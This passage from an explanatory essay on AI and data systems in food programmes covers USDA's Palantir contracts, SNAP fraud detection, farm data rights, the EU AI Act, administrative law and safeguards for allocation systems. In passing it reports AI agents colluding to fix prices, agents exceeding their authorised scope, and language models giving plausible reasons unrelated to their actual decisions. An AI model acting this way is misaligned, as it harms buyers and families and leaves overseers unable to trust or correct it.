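Critics worry more about who else will see the data. Lauren Penneys, another Palantir executive, told FedScoop that other agencies would have no access and that the project involved no surveillance. USDA did not answer FedScoop's questions on either point. The official description of the $94.7 million order mentions "possible external agency data integration". In April, another notice in the Federal Register (2026) proposed to let the Treasury use twelve sets of USDA records to prevent improper payments. EPIC (2026), an American privacy organisation, and three other groups objected. A 2008 law forbids USDA and its contractors to disclose most of what farmers report about their land to join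 a programme, but it has exceptions for agencies that help run those programmes. Penneys may be right about access to the platform today, but USDA can still send records from it to others where the law allows.

Yanasa TV's critique *One Farmer, One File* imagines a future government that labels farms as high-risk because of their water use, ties subsidies to new policy goals, and sets enforcement priorities with predictive models instead of inspections. Tying subsidies to policy goals doesn't require new software, and the United States has tied some farm subsidies to conservation rules since 1985. A unified file would make such rules much easier to enforce, because an official could check a farm against three agencies' records in one search.

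| Function | What public documents show by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Filling in payment applications | USDA used it for the Farmer Bridge payments |
| Recording acreage on a digital map | USDA says every county uses it |
| Importing data from farm machinery | USDA hopes to start by spring 2027 |
| Continuous compliance monitoring and automatic risk alerts | USDA listed them as requirements when it chose Palantir, without saying how it would use them on farms |
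| Finding fraud in food benefits | USDA ran a short pilot and then placed a much larger order |
| Refusing subsidies to farms that a model rates as risky | Critics fear it, but they cite no case |

The food-benefit orders deserve more attention. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helped 42 million Americans buy groceries in 2025. In a request for government records, EPIC (2026) describes a $250,000 pilot that was to use Palantir's software to identify SNAP fraud from April to June 2026. A one-year order for a platform called Starlight followed four days later, and EPIC gives its value as both $27.9 million and $29.4 million. Very little is public about what either system does. EPIC is concerned that inaccurate fraud detection could cut off eligible people, as happened in Telangana. A family that loses SNAP may be short of food the same week, a more immediate harm than the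 hard year a farmer may face after losing a bridge payment. If a fraud-detection system wrongly flagged 1% of recipients, that would be 420,000 people.

### Who owns what the tractor records

Private companies hold much of the data that USDA now wants to import. Modern tractors and combines record where they planted, how much they sprayed and what each part of a field yielded. Farmers usually store this data on a platform such as Deere's Operations Center or Climate FieldView, owned by the seed and pesticide company Bayer. Fordyce met with Deere, Bayer and other companies in Washington to plan how their data could fill in acreage reports.

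American law gives farmers no clear property right in facts about their fields, so a farmer's contract with a data platform largely determines who may use that information. In 2014 farm organisations and technology companies agreed on voluntary principles, including that farmers own the information their farms generate. But a farmer may own her yield maps and still be unable to open them in any other program. A seed company that can see yields on thousands of farms could also learn which growers would pay more for seed. The voluntary principles require companies to tell farmers how they use the data.

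The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected machines obtain the data their machines generate and have it sent to another company. From January 2027, it also bars cloud providers from charging customers for switching to a competitor. These rights make switching cheaper, but someone still has to build a service worth switching to.

Control of software can matter as much as control of data. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Deere, alleging that it reserved its full repair software for authorised dealers and so forced farmers to use those dealers. Deere denied breaking the law. A breakdown during harvest leaves little time to look for another mechanic, so whoever controls the repair software has considerable bargaining power even over a farmer who owns the tractor outright.

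### When competitors read the same report

Sharing data can also help sellers at the expense of buyers. Agri Stats, a company in Indiana, collected detailed figures on prices, costs and output from competing American meat processors and sent them reports comparing their results. The US Justice Department sued it in September 2023. According to the complaint, its customers accounted for more than 90% of chicken sales, and they used the reports to raise prices and restrict supply. It also alleges that Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. Agri Stats denied this and argued that its reports made processors more efficient. In May 2024 a federal judge in Minnesota refused to dismiss the case because the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation.

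Fast information can weaken competition even if nobody agrees on a price, because rivals can match a price cut before the seller gains much from it. Suppose a processor sells 100 tonnes a week at a profit of $200 a tonne. If it cuts its price by $20, it sells 140 tonnes and earns $5,200 more each week until its rivals match the cut. After that, it sells 100 tonnes again and earns $2,000 less each week than it did before the cut.

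| Rivals notice after | Effect of the price cut on profit over a year |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks | $83,200 more |
| 14 weeks | $3,200 less |
| 1 week | $96,800 less |

A processor whose rivals see its prices within a week has little reason to cut them. American guidance generally tolerated competitors sharing such data through a third party if the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed, and no firm accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in February 2023, partly because modern software can draw conclusions from older and more aggregated data.

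A shared AI adviser could have the same effect without a printed report. If most grain traders used one developer's system and it learned from all their sales, its advice to each trader could take account of rivals' plans. Unlike the vending-machine agents that fixed prices by message, these traders would leave no messages to read, so a competition authority would have to inspect the data the adviser used.

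### Food and the EU AI Act

Competition law protects buyers from sellers who coordinate, but it does little to help a family that disputes a decision about its benefits. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A European version of the Telangana software would almost certainly fall into this category.

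Developers of high-risk systems must test and document them, keep logs, and design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Before using one, an authority must assess its effects on people's rights, and it must assign trained staff with the power to intervene. Anyone harmed by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

The Act exempts a system on the list if it does only preparatory or narrow procedural work and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals. An agency might therefore claim the exemption for a program that puts application forms into a standard format, but not for one that predicts which families are cheating. In a related 2023 ruling under data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly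 on it. That comes close to a legal test of real authority, because the court looked at what determined the outcome and not only at who signed.

The category for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in food supply. A 2022 EU law on the resilience of critical services does include large food producers and distributors, so the omission does not mean that the EU considers food supply unimportant. Because of this omission, a system that directed most of a country's grain lorries would fall outside the high-risk list unless it also performed a listed function, such as deciding on individual benefits. If it failed as UNFI's network did in 2025, shops could run short even though nobody had broken the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

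An amending law has postponed even the rules on benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers and standards bodies had asked for time to finish the technical standards. Until then, families whose benefits depend on such systems have to rely on older law and on the Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring, which has applied since February 2025. The ban would cover an authority that used a general score of people's behaviour to punish them in an unrelated area, for instance by cutting a family's food benefit.

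### What officials already owe the people they decide for

Governments delegated decisions to experts and contractors long before AI, and administrative law sets conditions for doing so. In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one in only one year, 1935. One of the cases involved a Brooklyn poultry business and a law that let trade groups draft binding codes for their own industries.

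The modern test for delegating government work to a private company is easy to pass. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much money the programme needs. The company's role was lawful because the agency set the policy and kept the final say. A ministry that bought an AI planner could make the same argument. But the test concerns whether officials can overrule the contractor, so they could pass it even if they approved every recommendation without reading it.

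A law that requires a ministry to bring as many of the poorest fifth as possible up to an adequate diet gives a planner far more guidance than one that requires it to "distribute food fairly". In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that machine learning suits the need for such precision well, because somebody has to state the objective exactly before the system can pursue it. This is convincing for WFP's Optimus, whose users enter their goals as numbers, but less so for a language model. The ministry may give the model a clear written instruction, but Park's experiments suggest that the vendor's training also influences whose interests the model puts first.

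Agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. American courts ask whether an agency considered the relevant facts and connected them rationally to its choice, and they judge it by the reasons it gave at the time. A language model can write a sensible reason for almost any decision, including one it reached on other grounds. A court could check whether the reason made sense, but not whether the decision was based on it. Logs of the data and rules the system used would be better evidence of how the decision was made than the model's explanation.

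In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments, since a person who qualifies may otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting. Under this rule, a ration continues until an officer has reviewed the case. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), however, the Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, and allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. American farmers can appeal a refused payment to USDA's National Appeals Division, where they can dispute the acreage recorded for them but not a payment rate that applies to everyone.

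These protections depend on courts with power over the decision-maker. The United Nations is immune from lawsuits in national courts, so a family that WFP removes from a list in Somalia has to rely on the agency's own complaints system.

Some scholars want legal duties to apply to the AI as well as to the officials who use it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that designers make AI agents refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when the people they work for order it. They are especially concerned about governments that replace officials with obedient AI agents. A grain system built this way would not withhold food after a court had ordered its release. But it would still do whatever the law allowed, and the government that set the Soviet grain quotas also made the law. The proposal would therefore protect people much better from officials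 who exceed their legal powers than from a legislature that gives officials too much power.

### What developers tell their models to refuse

Some AI companies have written similar limits themselves. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. It uses the argument about officials who can say no, and asks Claude to see itself as one of the many hands that such a seizure has always needed. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gained power through a fair process, whether elections, courts or a free press can check it, and whether those who hold it act openly. Claude must always refuse to help with the most extreme attempts to take control of a society.

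OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, are less detailed on this subject. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance, for excluding or manipulating people on a large scale, or for weakening their participation in civic life. Its 2018 charter also commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

These rules would be hard to apply in a food system. A model that plans lorry routes might receive only an instruction to delay deliveries to one district for a week. The reason could be a flooded bridge or a plan to punish the district's voters, and the model might be unable to determine which. If it refused every such instruction, it would be useless in a flood. The rules are more likely to work when an official states the aim openly, but someone planning an abuse would avoid doing so.

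The companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution and says the document does not fully cover some specialised models. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. Customers learn of such changes when the company announces them, and the growers and families who depend on those customers have no vote on them. Published rules also describe what a company intends, and a model may do something else, as the agents that exceeded their authorised scope in 2026 did.

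A ministry can reduce this dependence with a contract that requires the supplier to give a year's notice before changing the model or its rules, and to let the ministry keep the old version until after the harvest. It could also run a freely available model on its own computers, so that no company could change the rules or cut off access. But then the ministry could retrain the model to remove its refusals. A country would probably accept that risk if it feared its supplier more than its own government, but it should not if it feared its government more.

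### Matching each safeguard to a failure

Each safeguard on an AI allocation system addresses particular failures and takes money or time that could have gone to feeding people. Many proposals for controlling these systems still list safeguards as if more were always better.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One body sets the objective and another runs the system | The operator changes whose needs come first | Slower changes in an emergency, and arguments about who caused a bad result |
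| Several suppliers | One supplier has a fault, raises its prices or withdraws | Duplicate contracts and staff, and weaker coordination |
| Portable data | The ministry cannot move its records | Common formats, regular test transfers and more copies to protect from theft |
| Physical reserves | Deliveries stop for weeks | Buying, storing and replacing grain |
| Appeal to a person | The system wrongly excludes a family that complains | Officers' pay, and food for ineligible families during reviews |
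| Expiry dates | Nobody reconsiders an old objective or contract | Repeated negotiations, and a gap if they fail |
| Tested manual fallback | The software stops and staff have forgotten how to work without it | Staff time, and poorer decisions on test days |

Reserves cover the widest range of failures, because people can eat stored maize whether a hacker, a drought or a contract dispute caused the shortage. Supplying a million adults with enough calories for twelve weeks, at one 50-kilogram sack each, would take 50,000 tonnes. At $300 a tonne, the grain would cost $15 million. If storage, spoilage and interest took 15% of its value each year, keeping it would cost $2.25 million a year, or $2.25 per person. But for the reserve to help, someone must be able to release the grain without instructions from the system that has failed.

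Keeping some staff who can do the work manually can partly pay for itself by limiting how much a supplier can raise its price. In the earlier lock-in example, a company charged $2 million a year for ration lists and could raise its price to almost $6 million before leaving became cheaper, because the ministry had dismissed its staff. Suppose the ministry had instead kept a quarter of the team for $1 million a year, which cut the cost of rebuilding from $10 million to $4 million. Leaving would then cost $24 million over five years, so the company could charge at most $3.8 million a year, on top of the $1 million for staff, before leaving became cheaper. If the company never raised its price, the ministry would have spent $1 million a year on protection it did not need. The remaining staff would also have to produce some real lists every season, because people who only monitor a system soon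 lose the skill.

Other safeguards are weak on their own. A ministry can use a contract's expiry date to leave only if its data is portable and it has a working alternative. USDA's agreement has yearly extensions, so it already has expiry dates. These would give the department much more bargaining power if it kept some of its old systems running until a rival supplier had shown that it could load the records and process a season's payments. This would cost money and delay the savings that justified the project.

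Having several suppliers helps in a commercial dispute, but it helps much less if their models make the same mistakes or if the reserves cannot cover the failure of any one supplier. Appeals protect only families who know how to appeal, so an agency should also visit a random sample of the families it has removed from the program. Separating the body that sets the objective from the operator helps only if that body can see the results by district and group, because an operator can obey the wording of the objective and still send less food to people it dislikes.

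Most of these measures would fail against a government that meant to starve a region, since it could dismiss the appeals officers, rewrite the system's objective and order every supplier to obey. Grain that the region stores and controls itself would be harder to take away, but a region with full stores might refuse to help a hungry neighbour. The national government would then need some power to move the grain, and a hostile successor could use that power to empty the stores.
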